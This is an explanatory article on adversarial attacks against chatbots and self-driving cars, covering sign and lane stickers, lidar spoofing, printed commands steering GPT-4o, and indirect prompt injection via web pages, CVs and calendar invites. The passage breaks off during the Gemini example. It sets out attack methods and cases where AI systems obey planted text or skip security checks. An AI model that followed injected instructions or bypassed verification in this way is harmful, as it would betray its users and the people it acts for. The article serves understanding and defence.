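# Cyber-attacks on AI Chatbots and Self-driving Cars, and the Standards That Classify Them

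## What is attacked when a product contains AI

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit how AI systems learn from and respond to data, and of defences against them. A conventional attacker looks for a way into a system, such as a stolen password, a programming error or an unguarded network connection, but someone attacking an AI system can often stay outside and change the data it takes in. Chatbots and self-driving cars both face these attacks, and in recent years standards bodies have tried to describe them in a common vocabulary.

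The clearest road case is in *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by Keen Security Lab, a research team at the Chinese technology company Tencent. The team stuck a few small markers on the ground at a junction and sent a Tesla Model S through it while Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was steering. The car's vision software classified the markers as a continuation of the lane line on its right. Halfway across the junction, the software mistook the real left-hand line for the right edge of the car's lane, and the car drove into the lane for oncoming traffic.

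In 2023, Microsoft's Edge browser had a sidebar in which its chatbot, Bing Chat, could read whatever page the user had open. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, found that text on the page could steer the chatbot, even if the text was invisible to the user. A user who asked for a summary might get the one the page's writer wanted. The same method could make the chatbot show disguised advertising or ask for personal details.

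Neither attack needed a password or a programming error that an update could fix. The Tesla's camera and network were working normally. The researchers had first tried to hide a real lane line from the system, but succeeded only with patches conspicuous enough for a driver to notice. They suspected that Tesla had trained the system on many broken and half-covered lines. That would make it good at finding faint lanes, and may also explain why three small marks were enough to make it detect a false one. Bing Chat was designed to follow instructions written in plain language. Greshake and colleagues argue that the distinction between data and instructions blurs once a chatbot also retrieves outside text.

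Planted instructions now appear outside the laboratory. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) confirmed instances across thousands of web pages and hosts, most of them built from a small set of recurring templates. Not all such texts are attacks. When Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, many of its early hits were articles and research papers about the technique. SecurityWeek reported that the instructions left after filtering included pranks, search-engine manipulation, attempts to keep AI agents away, and some malicious attacks. There is less evidence about attacks on cars outside the laboratory. Tesla told the Tencent team in 2019 that it had never seen a customer affected by any of the research, but Tesla had an interest in saying so and could report only what it had noticed.

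### A conventional intrusion: the 2015 Jeep hack

Four years before the sticker test, security researchers Valasek and Miller used ordinary hacking to take remote control of an unmodified Jeep Cherokee. They describe the attack in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (2015). The car's radio and touchscreen unit had a cellular connection and exposed a service that accepted commands from outside, which they used to run their own code on the unit. They could not yet control the brakes or steering, because commands to those parts travel over the car's internal network, the CAN bus, and the compromised processor could not write to it directly. They therefore replaced the software on a second chip that could.

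A Wired reporter who sat in the Jeep as the researchers' test subject said their commands reached the dashboard functions, steering, brakes and transmission from a laptop that might be across the country (Fortune, 2015). According to the researchers' paper, the messages that disabled the brakes worked only at low speed, because the Jeep's computers typically ignored diagnostic commands above 5 to 10 miles per hour. Taking full control of the steering was subject to the same speed limit, because the researchers first had to silence the parking-assist computer.

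The researchers told the manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler (FCA), about the exposed service in October 2014. On 16 July 2015, FCA released a patch that stopped the car from accepting incoming network connections. Eight days later the mobile carrier Sprint blocked the traffic the attack used, and FCA recalled 1.4 million vehicles. According to FCA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2016), the remedy had reached 1,134,759 of 1,416,709 vehicles, or about 80%, by July 2016.

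The Jeep's fault was in a specific place, so engineers could fix it, test the fix and count the cars they had repaired. The sticker attack has no single fault to patch. The Tencent team suggested that a car should recognise when a lane leads into opposing traffic and ignore that lane. This would probably stop the attack they tested, but it would not by itself prevent other arrangements of markings from causing different errors.

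A product that contains AI faces both kinds of attack. In the same project, the Tencent team broke into the Tesla's Autopilot computer and turned the steering wheel with a wireless gamepad. According to Tencent Keen Security Lab, Tesla replied that it had fixed the main vulnerability before the team reported its work. Automation can also expose more of a car to conventional attacks. Valasek and Miller observed that steering systems had begun to accept commands over the internal network because automatic parking and lane keeping require it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that many AI systems are also open to traditional attacks, including attacks on the platforms that host them, and leaves those attacks to existing cybersecurity taxonomies.

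### From camera to steering

This account of how data moved through the Model S is an outside reconstruction, which the Tencent team made by taking apart one 2018 version of the car's software. Cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors supplied the raw signals. Software adjusted the camera images and passed them to a neural network, a program whose numerical settings are fitted to examples. To the researchers' surprise, a single network did most of the perception work. Further code picked out the lane lines, filtered out false detections and added the result to a constantly updated map of the surroundings. A controller then located the car on that map and planned its course, mostly by fixed strategy. Another program turned the plan into steering messages, which a gateway chip forwarded to the power steering.

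An outsider can attack the start of this path by changing what the camera sees, using a sticker, an altered sign or, as the researchers proposed, a screen on the back of the car in front. An outsider can reach the other end through wireless connections. In the gamepad demonstration, the team tampered with the program that writes the steering messages, so what the cameras saw no longer affected the steering. The controller in the middle has no direct contact with the outside, and the researchers never needed to attack it because a false lane on the map was enough to change the car's course.

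The researchers concluded that the driving decision in their test of that version depended only on camera-based lane recognition, so no second source could correct the error the stickers caused. By contrast, when the Jeep's brake computer received forged commands to brake alongside genuine messages not to, it switched collision prevention off. This disabled a safety feature but also removed an easy way for the attackers to apply the brakes.

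Whether a false lane causes a crash also depends on who is driving. With driver assistance, the system may steer and control speed, but a person must watch the road and be ready to take over. With automated driving, the system does all the driving, at least under stated conditions, and the person does not have to supervise it. Engineers rate driving systems from Level 0 to Level 5, and automated driving begins at Level 3. The Tencent team put Autopilot at Level 2, so it counts as driver assistance, although headlines often call such cars self-driving.

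Tesla called the lane test "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot with the wheel or brakes and should always be prepared to. FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* cited experts who considered the trick outside the accepted scope of attacks on autonomous vehicles. Tesla's argument is reasonable for an alert driver with time to react, but it doesn't apply to a car in which nobody is watching. The experiment doesn't establish what would happen in such a car either, because an automated vehicle may check its cameras against other sensors and a stored map.

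### From text to action

A chatbot consists of a large language model, which is a network trained to continue text, and the ordinary software around it. The developer writes system instructions that set the chatbot's role and limits, and the user adds a question. If answering requires outside material, the software retrieves documents, emails or web pages and adds their text to the input. The model usually receives all of this as one sequence and generates either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as a search engine or an email account. The software carries out the request and returns the result to the model. A system that uses tools to take actions as well as answer questions is called an agent.

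The user can write to this sequence directly, and a third party can write to it through anything the software retrieves, as in the Bing Chat test. Security researchers call the second route indirect prompt injection. In 2026, Unit 42, a security vendor's research group, observed attackers exploiting harmless features such as page summaries in this way. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) adds that the attack may work without any input from the user, and that the problem cannot be solved once and then set aside.

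The harm an attack on a chatbot can do depends largely on the chatbot's tools. A chatbot with no tools can mislead its user, for example by giving a false summary or recommending a fraudulent site. Greshake and colleagues describe how, if an assistant can read and send email, one incoming message could make it forward private data or send copies of the planted instructions to other people, much as a computer worm spreads. If the assistant stores the instructions in its memory, the attack can outlast the conversation. Planted text can request any action the tools allow, whereas a car's perception software can pass only a limited range of errors to the rest of the driving system, such as a lane in the wrong place.

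### Stages, knowledge and goals

Both opening cases happened during deployment, when a finished model processes new data. An attacker can also act earlier, during training, when developers fit the model to examples. Corrupting those examples is called poisoning, and its effects may appear only after the product reaches its users.

Attacks are classified by how much the attacker knows about the system. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge, including the training data and internal design. A black-box attack assumes little or none, though the attacker may be able to submit inputs and see the results. Gray-box attacks fall in between. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, and say that analysts study white-box attacks mainly to test a system against the worst case. The Tencent project shows why a single label can be hard to assign. The team had complete control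 of its own test car and could feed images straight into the vision software, yet it had to treat the network as a black box. Carrying out the road attack on someone else's car required no access to that car, so discovering an attack can take far more skill and equipment than repeating it.

Security specialists classify an attacker's aims by the property under attack. Integrity means that the system does what its makers intended, and both opening cases violated it. Availability means that people can use the system when they need it; an attacker violates it by making a chatbot fail on every request. Confidentiality means that only those entitled to information can access it. Vassilev and colleagues mostly call this "privacy", which covers both leaks of training data and theft of details about the model.

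These goals classify attacks by what went wrong, regardless of how serious the result was. The Tencent team also made the Tesla's windscreen wipers start in dry weather by showing the car a pattern on a television screen. Both this and making the car drive into oncoming traffic are integrity violations. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend an acceptable level of risk because, they say, it depends on how the system is used.

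### Taxonomies, standards and laws

A taxonomy sorts attacks into named classes, so that a carmaker and a chatbot company can describe similar attacks in the same words, but it does not oblige either of them to do anything. A voluntary standard sets out practices or requirements that an organisation may choose to follow, or that a customer may demand in a contract.

A harmonised standard is a European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal. A product that meets it is presumed to conform to the legal requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer may use another method, but must then show that the product complies. The duty to comply comes from a binding regulation, which an authority can enforce.

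The Jeep recall shows the difference legal force makes. FCA told owners in *Radio Security Vulnerability*, its notice under the US National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, that it had decided a safety-related defect existed. The Act dates from 1966, long before connected cars, but it could cover a software vulnerability because its concept of a safety defect is broad.

NIST's taxonomy is voluntary guidance, and the 2025 edition states that it establishes no legal standard or requirement. NIST computer scientist Apostol Vassilev called the taxonomy "a new standard" in a presentation on the first edition, which is compatible with that statement if he meant a standard terminology. Other bodies can still build on that terminology, and in slides on the 2025 edition, NIST presents its new index of attacks as a help to companies that build compliance-checking products.

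### Chatbots and cars under one heading

That first edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024), appeared on 4 January 2024 and covered attacks on both predictive AI, which classifies or estimates, and generative AI, which produces content. A car's vision system is predictive, while a chatbot is generative. NIST's announcement gave the example of a driverless car that stray road markings send towards oncoming traffic, and used chatbots that learn or repeat abusive language to explain other attacks. It treated the products together on the grounds that both depend on data that may not be trustworthy, during training and afterwards. It listed the main types of attack as evasion, poisoning, privacy and abuse.

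Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Fortifies Chatbots and Self-Driving Cars Against Digital Threats* repeated the pairing of chatbots with self-driving cars. It described generative AI as a sub-category of predictive AI, whereas the 2025 edition of NIST's publication treats them as two broad classes. The headline also overstated NIST's work, which named attacks and collected known countermeasures but did not fortify any product. In its announcement, NIST warned developers and users to distrust anyone who claimed to have a foolproof defence.

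## How altered signs and false sensor signals mislead a self-driving car

Sending a Tesla into the wrong lane with stickers was an evasion attack, which changes the input to a finished model so that it gives a wrong output. This leaves the model itself unchanged, unlike a backdoor attack, in which someone plants hidden behaviour during training. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. They usually find one by automated search, and the mathematics of that search helps explain why tiny changes that work on a computer can fail on a road.

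### The search for a small change

Let x be an image, written as a list of pixel values, and let f be the model that assigns it a class. The attacker picks a wrong class y*, such as "speed limit 45" for a picture of a stop sign, and looks for the smallest change δ for which f(x + δ) = y*. This is hard to solve directly, so researchers combine the two demands into one quantity and minimise that:

λ‖δ‖ + J(f(x + δ), y*)

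The first term measures the size of the change. The second, the loss, measures how far the model's output is from the class the attacker wants. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Developers train a model in much the same way, except that they adjust the model's settings, while the attacker leaves those fixed and adjusts the image.

A simple linear model shows why the change can be small. Suppose a model multiplies each of 10,000 inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight and adds the results to get a score. The weights average 0.01 in absolute value. An attacker raises every input with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers every input with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change pushes the score in the same direction by 0.0001 on average, so together they shift it by 1.0. If the model separates two classes at a score of zero, this is enough to flip any image that scored less than 1.0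 on the correct side. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by about 0.01 if the weights were equal in size. A model can therefore cope well with a noisy camera and still fail against a pattern an attacker has chosen.

A neural network isn't linear, but it often behaves almost linearly over small changes. An attacker who knows the network can calculate how a slight change in each pixel would affect the loss, and use those values as the weights in the example. Tencent Keen Security Lab reproduces a well-known case from 2014, in which Goodfellow and colleagues added faint noise to a photograph of a panda. The network classified the original as a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered picture, which looked the same to a person, as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

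The Tencent team could not make this calculation for the Tesla's black-box networks, so for the windscreen wipers it used a search that needs only the network's outputs. The researchers generated 50 random noise patterns and had the car's computer score each one for rain. They then repeatedly moved each pattern towards a mix of its own best earlier version and the best version in the whole group. The rain score of a dry image rose from 0.0113 to 0.8204, though the picture looked almost unchanged. Each trial took at least a second, which ruled out methods that need a great many trials.

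### Patterns that survive distance and angle

That noise was useless outside the computer because nobody can set every pixel a car's camera records. For the television test, the team instead had the search score each picture as the car's camera saw it on the screen. A road sign is harder to attack because the car sees it from changing distances and angles and in varying light. The attacker also can't control the background, and a printer can't reproduce every colour.

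The usual answer is expectation over transformation. The attacker no longer looks for a change that works on one image, but for one that works on average across many versions of the scene. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, applied this idea to road signs. They photographed signs at different distances and angles and in different light, and made further versions by cropping, brightening and distorting the pictures. Their search then minimised:

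λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + average over i of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*)

xᵢ is one version of the scene, and Tᵢ turns or shrinks the pattern to match the sign in it. M is a mask that confines the pattern to chosen parts of the sign, and NPS is a penalty for colours that a printer cannot produce. A pattern that works from only one viewpoint does badly because the average includes all the others. To place the mask, the researchers first ran the search on the whole sign, with a rule that favoured few changes, and saw where the changes gathered. The pattern had to be visible to the camera, so they shaped the mask like graffiti, which drivers are used to seeing.

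The researchers trained two sign classifiers and attacked them with full knowledge of their design. In stationary tests, they photographed a stop sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, at 5 to 40 feet. A poster covering the whole sign made the first classifier output "speed limit 45" every time, as did a set of black and white stickers. Stickers arranged as graffiti words succeeded in 66.67% of the images. The researchers then drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph, filming with a smartphone on the car, and classified every tenth frame. The black and white stickers succeeded in 84.8% of those frames. Stickers made for the second classifier succeeded in 80% of the stationary images and 87.5% of the frames.

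These figures are for classifiers given pictures of signs already cropped by hand. When the researchers cropped the pictures semi-randomly, the share classified as they wanted fell to 70% for the first classifier and 60% for the second. A car also needs a detector to find the sign in the scene. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) reports that Lu and colleagues found the stop-sign stickers did not fool the best detectors of the time. Eykholt's group replied that an improved version of its method did fool one.

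Two tests from 2019 used production cars, unlike the work described above, which did not involve software that a carmaker had sold. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, using altered speed-limit signs in real driving conditions. In Tencent's lane test, the team first painted three tiny squares into a camera image, and the vision software identified them as a lane with high confidence. The team then looked for a junction where stickers could do the same. Its report does not give the number of attempts in the road test, so the result shows that the error can happen but not how often.

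### False echoes

Many automated vehicles also carry lidar, a sensor that fires laser pulses and times their echoes. The distance to an object is half the travel time multiplied by the speed of light, so an echo after 200 nanoseconds means an object is about 30 metres away. The sensor turns thousands of these echoes into a cloud of points. An attacker with a laser of the right wavelength can send false echoes to the sensor. If one arrives 100 nanoseconds after the lidar fires, it will register as an object 15 metres away.

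*Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes an attack that adds false points to the readings of a Velodyne VLP-16 lidar. A light detector picks up the lidar's pulse, a delay circuit waits for a set time, and the attacker's laser fires into the next cycle. The researchers produced false points across an 8-degree horizontal angle at more than 10 metres and used them to target Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) reports up to 200 stable false points in an attack that, unlike the earlier one, does not require the attacker to know the perception model.

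*You Can't See Me* (2022) adapted the method to make real objects disappear. The attacker creates false echoes that appear to come from closer than the lidar's minimum working distance. The sensor discards these as invalid and loses the genuine echoes with them.

All three attacks depend on predicting when the lidar will fire. Newer sensors vary that timing at random, and some also give their pulses a pattern, or fingerprint, so that the receiver can recognise them. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey, reports that Sato and colleagues tested these newer sensors and found that the new features make it hard to inject an object of a chosen shape. They also found a removal attack that needs no synchronisation. It floods the receiver with pulses at a far higher rate than the lidar's own, which drowns out the true echoes from an object such as a pedestrian.

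Research from 2026 has moved towards repairing the sensor. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) notes that cars using random timing and fingerprints can still fail to detect pedestrians, and that a flooded point cloud is close to random noise. As its title indicates, it instead works from the full light signal before the sensor reduces it to points. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) builds the defence into a chip. The design assumes that an attacker may know how the defence works but can't predict the random values the lidar picks for each shot. Allowing for this knowledge is sensible for a product on sale, because an attacker can buy one and take it apart.

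False lidar points can also mislead a vehicle about where it is. Some vehicles compare each lidar scan with earlier ones to build a map and track their position on it. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *D-SLAMSpoof*, shifted this estimated position by injecting moving patterns of points. The attack worked even in cities and buildings, where earlier attacks had failed because landmarks were plentiful. Their defence uses motion sensors that most such vehicles already have. If the lidar shows a sideways jump that the motion sensors did not detect, the system treats the lidar as compromised.

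Most of these attacks are difficult in practice because they require precise aim. According to *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), an attacker must keep a laser pointed precisely at the sensor for as long as the effect is to last, which is hard when the vehicle is moving. The paper proposes an attack that avoids this problem by using malware already inside the lidar, which makes it closer to a conventional intrusion.

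### Academic attacks on commercial cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports the most informative test of altered signs. The researchers tried published attacks on the built-in sign recognition of four cars. The cars were four of these five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. The researchers agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which four they tested, or which result belongs to which car. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed-limit signs, and the fourth, which the paper calls C2, recognised both.

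The attacks were stickers meant to hide a sign from the system. Wang's team chose the three published methods, including Eykholt's, that had worked in the physical world on models other than those they were designed for. None of the inventors had released their code, so the team rebuilt the methods with the inventors' help. The team also had no access to the cars' software, so it used two public detectors, known as surrogate models, to design the patterns and relied on the patterns also working on the cars. Three methods, two surrogates and five pairings of car and sign gave 30 combinations.

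For each one, a researcher drove past the sign three times at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park, on sunny afternoons. All five pairings recognised the clean signs every time. Only two of the 30 attacks worked, or 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar academic models. Both were against C2's recognition of stop signs and worked in all three runs. One of them used Eykholt's method, which had transferred only 18.9% of the time between academic models. The method with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, although its inventors had reported success against a commercial vehicle.

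The two successful attacks matter to anyone who drives a C2, and the team reported them to the manufacturer. For the other cars, the result applies only to these three methods, in bright light and at low speed, and a pattern designed on a better surrogate model might work better. Wang and colleagues estimate that their findings apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate seems high, because it counts all the sales of five brands, while the team tested only one model from each of four.

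Wang and colleagues also found that some cars store a sign's type and position until they have passed its location, which the team calls spatial memorisation. The team placed a sign in view of a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking, by contrast, keeps a detection for about three seconds at most.

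Hiding a sign is harder, and faking one easier, when the car remembers the signs it registers. One clear view is enough for the car to store a sign, so a sticker meant to hide it must work every time the car could register it, whereas a fake sign needs to work only once. If the car has five chances to register a sign and an attack works half the time at each, the chance of hiding a real sign throughout is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, and the chance that a fake sign registers at least once is about 97%. Earlier papers averaged the success rate over the whole approach and would have reported 50% for both attacks.

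When Wang's team applied this reasoning to published attacks on the models they were designed for, the success rate of Eykholt's method at hiding a stop sign fell from 56.8% to 6.6%. The hiding version of another method scored 45.1% and the faking version 87.6%, although averaging frame by frame had put the hiding version ahead.

The corrected figures depend on how long a car needs to see a sign before storing it, which is uncertain. The tests showed only that one second is enough, so the team averaged over values from 0.05 seconds to 1 second. For example, an attack might have a 90% probability of hiding a sign at each chance the car has to see it. If the car approaches from 30 metres at 25 mph, the team's formula gives an overall success rate of about 75% if the car needs a full second, but about 0.3% if it needs 0.05 seconds. The formula also treats each chance as independent. A sticker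 that works at 20 metres will probably work at 19 too, so the true success rate for hiding attacks may be higher.

Memory cannot explain all the failed attacks on the rooftop either. The one car that did not remember signs resisted every attack, and the only car that the attacks fooled did remember them. Wang and colleagues say memory may be one major factor, but they could not establish the others from outside the systems. Commercial systems may differ too much from the public detectors the team used to design its patterns.

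### Road signs that work as commands

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in words. In DriveLM, a research system, the model answers a series of questions about the view from six cameras, such as whether a pedestrian is ahead, and then a question about what the car should do. A model that can read a sign may also follow instructions written on it, which would be a form of indirect prompt injection, the attack that worked on Bing Chat.

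Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested this with signs that anyone can read. Holding up a sign often failed. When pedestrians were crossing, DriveLM correctly stopped despite a sign reading "Proceed", but it went ahead when the researchers changed the sign's colours and kept the word. They therefore automated the search for effective signs, using a second language model to generate a list of short commands based on feedback about which ones had worked. An optimiser then chose the best combination of wording and colours across several images of a scene. The method needs only the target model's answers, though it assumes that the attacker knows the developer's instructions to the model.

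When DriveLM ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, the signs made it give the attacker's chosen command 81.92% of the time on images that the search had not used, compared with 2.08% without a sign. With InternVL, a smaller open model, the rate was 51.25% with a sign and 33.08% without one, so the signs had a much weaker effect. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o was easier to steer because it reads text better. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so a passer-by might not understand the command on a sign.

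The team then printed the signs and photographed them with the camera of a small robot car, with another robot blocking its path. GPT-4o should have told the car to stop. It told the car to proceed in 87.76% of cases when the other robot carried a sign, compared with 4.28% when it did not. In one answer, GPT-4o identified the risk of a collision but then interpreted "PROCEED ONWARD" on the sign to mean that moving forward was safe. The model chose the wrong action despite recognizing the scene correctly, which is a different failure from misreading a stop sign.

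The tests used two general-purpose models that had no special training for driving and that newer models have since replaced, so the results do not show that a car on sale would obey such a sign. But the problem will probably outlast these models. A car could ignore all written instructions except those from approved sources, but road workers direct traffic with handheld signs, and Burbano and colleagues note that automated cars already struggle with these signs. They conclude that the system has to judge whether an instruction makes sense in the situation, which is much harder than filtering out text.

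### From a wrong reading to a wrong movement

Most of these experiments ended before the car took any action. The table groups the main experiments by setting and by what the researchers counted as success.

| Setting | Experiment | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory: fixed camera | Eykholt and colleagues | Classifier labels a stop sign as a speed limit | 66.67% to 100% of images |
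| Laboratory: small robot car | Burbano and colleagues | Model answers "proceed" when it should answer "stop" | 42.14% to 92.50% of cases |
| Closed site: rooftop at 5 mph | Wang and colleagues | Car fails to display the sign to the driver | 2 of 30 combinations |
| Test drive with a smartphone camera | Eykholt and colleagues | Classifier mislabels frames of the video | 84.8% to 100% of frames |
| Test drive on a Tesla | Tencent Keen Security Lab | Car steers into the oncoming lane | Succeeded; no rate given |
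| Driving conditions described as real-world | *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* | Commercial system misreads a speed limit | "Consistent", according to the paper |

Only the Tencent test changed the path of a full-size car. Researchers staged all of these experiments, so they are not evidence that criminals attack cars this way.

A car can correct a misread sign at several points before it makes a wrong movement. Eykholt and colleagues expect a car to classify only some of the frames and take a majority vote. This removes errors that appear in a few frames, but it would not stop an attack that works in 84.8% of them. Tracking keeps a sign on record when detection fails for a few seconds, and spatial memory can keep it there for the whole approach. Both help against attacks that hide signs, but the same memory makes fake signs more effective.

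When a car mistakes one sign for another, the outcome depends on whether a later reading of the sign replaces an earlier one. If it does, an attack on a speed-limit sign has to work at close range, just before the car passes. Otherwise, the car acts on its first reading, taken from far away. Wang and colleagues raised this question but did not test it.

A stored map is a second safeguard. If it lists a stop sign at a junction, the car can stop even if the camera misses the sign. The rooftop tests provide little evidence about this safeguard, because no map would include the signs that researchers had put up temporarily. Wang's team also found no evidence that the brands it tested combine the camera with any other source to read signs. A map can also expose a fake sign, but a car that relied only on its map would ignore a real temporary sign at roadworks.

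Other sensors provide a third check, though only on what they can measure. Lidar and radar can't read a speed limit, but they can detect a truck crossing the junction, so a car that has missed a stop sign may still brake for the traffic. The Tesla in Tencent's lane test had no such check on its camera. Better sensing would not have helped against commands on signs, because the model already had information about the obstacle. An emergency brake that responds directly to obstacles would help, provided the language model could not override it.

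The driver, if there is one, is the last check. In the cars that Wang and colleagues tested, sign recognition mainly informs the driver, who can usually see the sign too.

### Training against attacks and proving resistance

Developers can also make the model itself harder to fool through adversarial training, in which they attack the model while training it. For each batch of images, an algorithm searches within a set limit for the change that does the most damage, and the developers train the model to give the correct answer on the altered images. This minimises the worst loss that any permitted change can cause, whereas ordinary training minimises the loss on clean images. Adversarial training is among the most effective defences known, but it multiplies the computation needed for training and usually reduces accuracy on normal images. It also protects mainly against the kind of change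 used in training, so a model trained against faint noise over the whole image may still be fooled by a bright sticker in one corner.

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, since a stronger search might find a change that the training missed. Randomised smoothing guarantees that the system's answer stays the same when the change to the image is below a certain size. The system makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If an attacker alters the image only slightly, the noisy copies stay largely the same, so the most common answer can't change.

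The guarantee is a radius around the image:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

In this formula, σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ is the probability of the most common class, and p₂ is the probability of the second most common. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For example, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise is 0.25, and the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, then the converted values are 2.33 and −2.33 and the radius is about 0.58. No change with an L2 distance smaller than the radius can alter the answer. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

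This is a small distance. In the linear example above, changing each of 10,000 inputs by 0.01 gives an L2 distance of 1.0, so even that barely visible change falls outside the guarantee. A sticker of 20 by 20 pixels in three colours has 1,200 values, and changing each by 0.5 gives a distance of about 17.3, some 30 times the radius. To cover the sticker at the same probabilities, the noise would have to be about 7.4, which would overwhelm a picture whose values only run from 0 to 1. The sticker could still fail to mislead the car, but the guarantee doesn't rule out its success.

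Other provable defences protect against any change an attacker makes within an area of limited size. Burbano and colleagues suggest extending these to signs that carry commands, but they have not built such a defence. Applying the same protection to everything in a car's view could make the car miss distant signs. A real stop sign far away may fill only 20 by 20 pixels, and a model that no patch of that size could influence would not detect it.

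## How hidden text takes over a chatbot

The printed signs that steered GPT-4o past an obstacle worked because language models do not reliably separate the instructions they should follow from the material they should only read. Chatbots have the same weakness, and they take in far more outside text than a car does. A few sentences in an email can be enough to exploit it, without a laser, printer or search algorithm.

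### One stream of text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it estimates how likely every possible token is to come next, given everything before it:

P(next token | developer's instructions + user's question + retrieved text + answer so far)

The software picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats the calculation. Developers usually label the parts of the sequence, for instance to mark where the user's question begins, but the model receives the labels as tokens too. Training makes the model more likely to follow the developer's text than a sentence in a retrieved document, but a well-chosen sentence can reverse that difference in probability.

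If a recruiter's software uses a model to check whether applicants meet a job's requirements, an applicant can hide a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. This example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), a post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* cites a May 2026 study of 196,682 CVs, roughly 1% of which contained hidden instructions.

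Programmers have dealt with a similar problem for nearly 30 years. Many websites store their data in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. A carelessly written website builds a command by pasting in whatever the visitor typed, such as a surname. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead can make the database run it, and may be able to copy or change everything in the database. This attack is called SQL injection, and parameterised queries reliably prevent it. The program sends the database a command with a gap in it and sends the visitor's text separately. The database then treats the text only as a value to put in the gap, even if it contains SQL.

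David C argues that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it leads developers to expect a similar cure for chatbots. A database handles commands and values differently, so engineers can enforce the separation. A language model processes all its input the same way, by predicting the next token, so engineers have no such separation to enforce. David C considers it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection the way parameterised queries prevent SQL injection.

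David C suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that is tricked into using its authority for someone who has none. Engineers can normally repair a confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to plan for the deception to succeed. His forecast is about current models, and he does not claim to have proved it, but it changes the developer's question from how to keep bad text out to what the system could do once bad text is in.

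### Who writes the attack

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who may try to make the chatbot abandon its assigned task, reveal the developer's hidden instructions, or produce material it was trained to refuse. People usually call the last of these jailbreaking. The attacker may set the request in a fictional scene, encode it in an unusual way, or demand a format that leaves no room for a refusal. Developers adjust their models in response, and researchers then find other methods.

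A direct attack can do little harm. TechTarget's *Prompt injection attacks* describes how a man persuaded a car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. The chatbot could only produce text, and the author, a professional security tester, was unimpressed because no dealership would honour the offer.

Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), relaying a report by 404 Media, describes how people used Meta's customer-service chatbot to take over Facebook and Instagram accounts, including those of Barack Obama and the cosmetics chain Sephora. They asked the chatbot to change the account's contact email or password, and when it requested a security code, they persuaded it to proceed without one. The only technical step was using a service that made them appear to be near the account's owner. The attacks succeeded because Meta had let the chatbot alter accounts without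 an independent check on who was asking.

In an indirect injection, like the one against Bing Chat, the user is normally the victim. Greshake and colleagues introduced the idea in 2023, when other researchers still assumed that the attacker was the person typing. They warned that instructions could be planted in web pages, emails, imported program code, and text that a user copies from a website and pastes into the chatbot. A short planted instruction could make the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere. They compared reading untrusted text to running an unknown program.

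Greshake's group also tested a code-completion tool and its own applications built on GPT-4. It reported only individual examples, without success rates, so the results showed that the attack was possible but not how reliable it was. They also showed that the attack takes little skill, because the attacker can write down a goal and leave the model to work out the details, whereas altering a stop sign requires a computer search for a pattern.

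### From an invitation to a leak

A flaw that the security company Miggo found in Google's Gemini assistant makes a clear example of the whole sequence. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes how it worked:

1. The attacker sends the target a calendar invitation and writes instructions in its description. Nothing happens yet.
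2. The user asks Gemini an ordinary question, such as whether there are any meetings on Tuesday. The software retrieves the calendar entries, including the attacker's, and adds them to the model's input.
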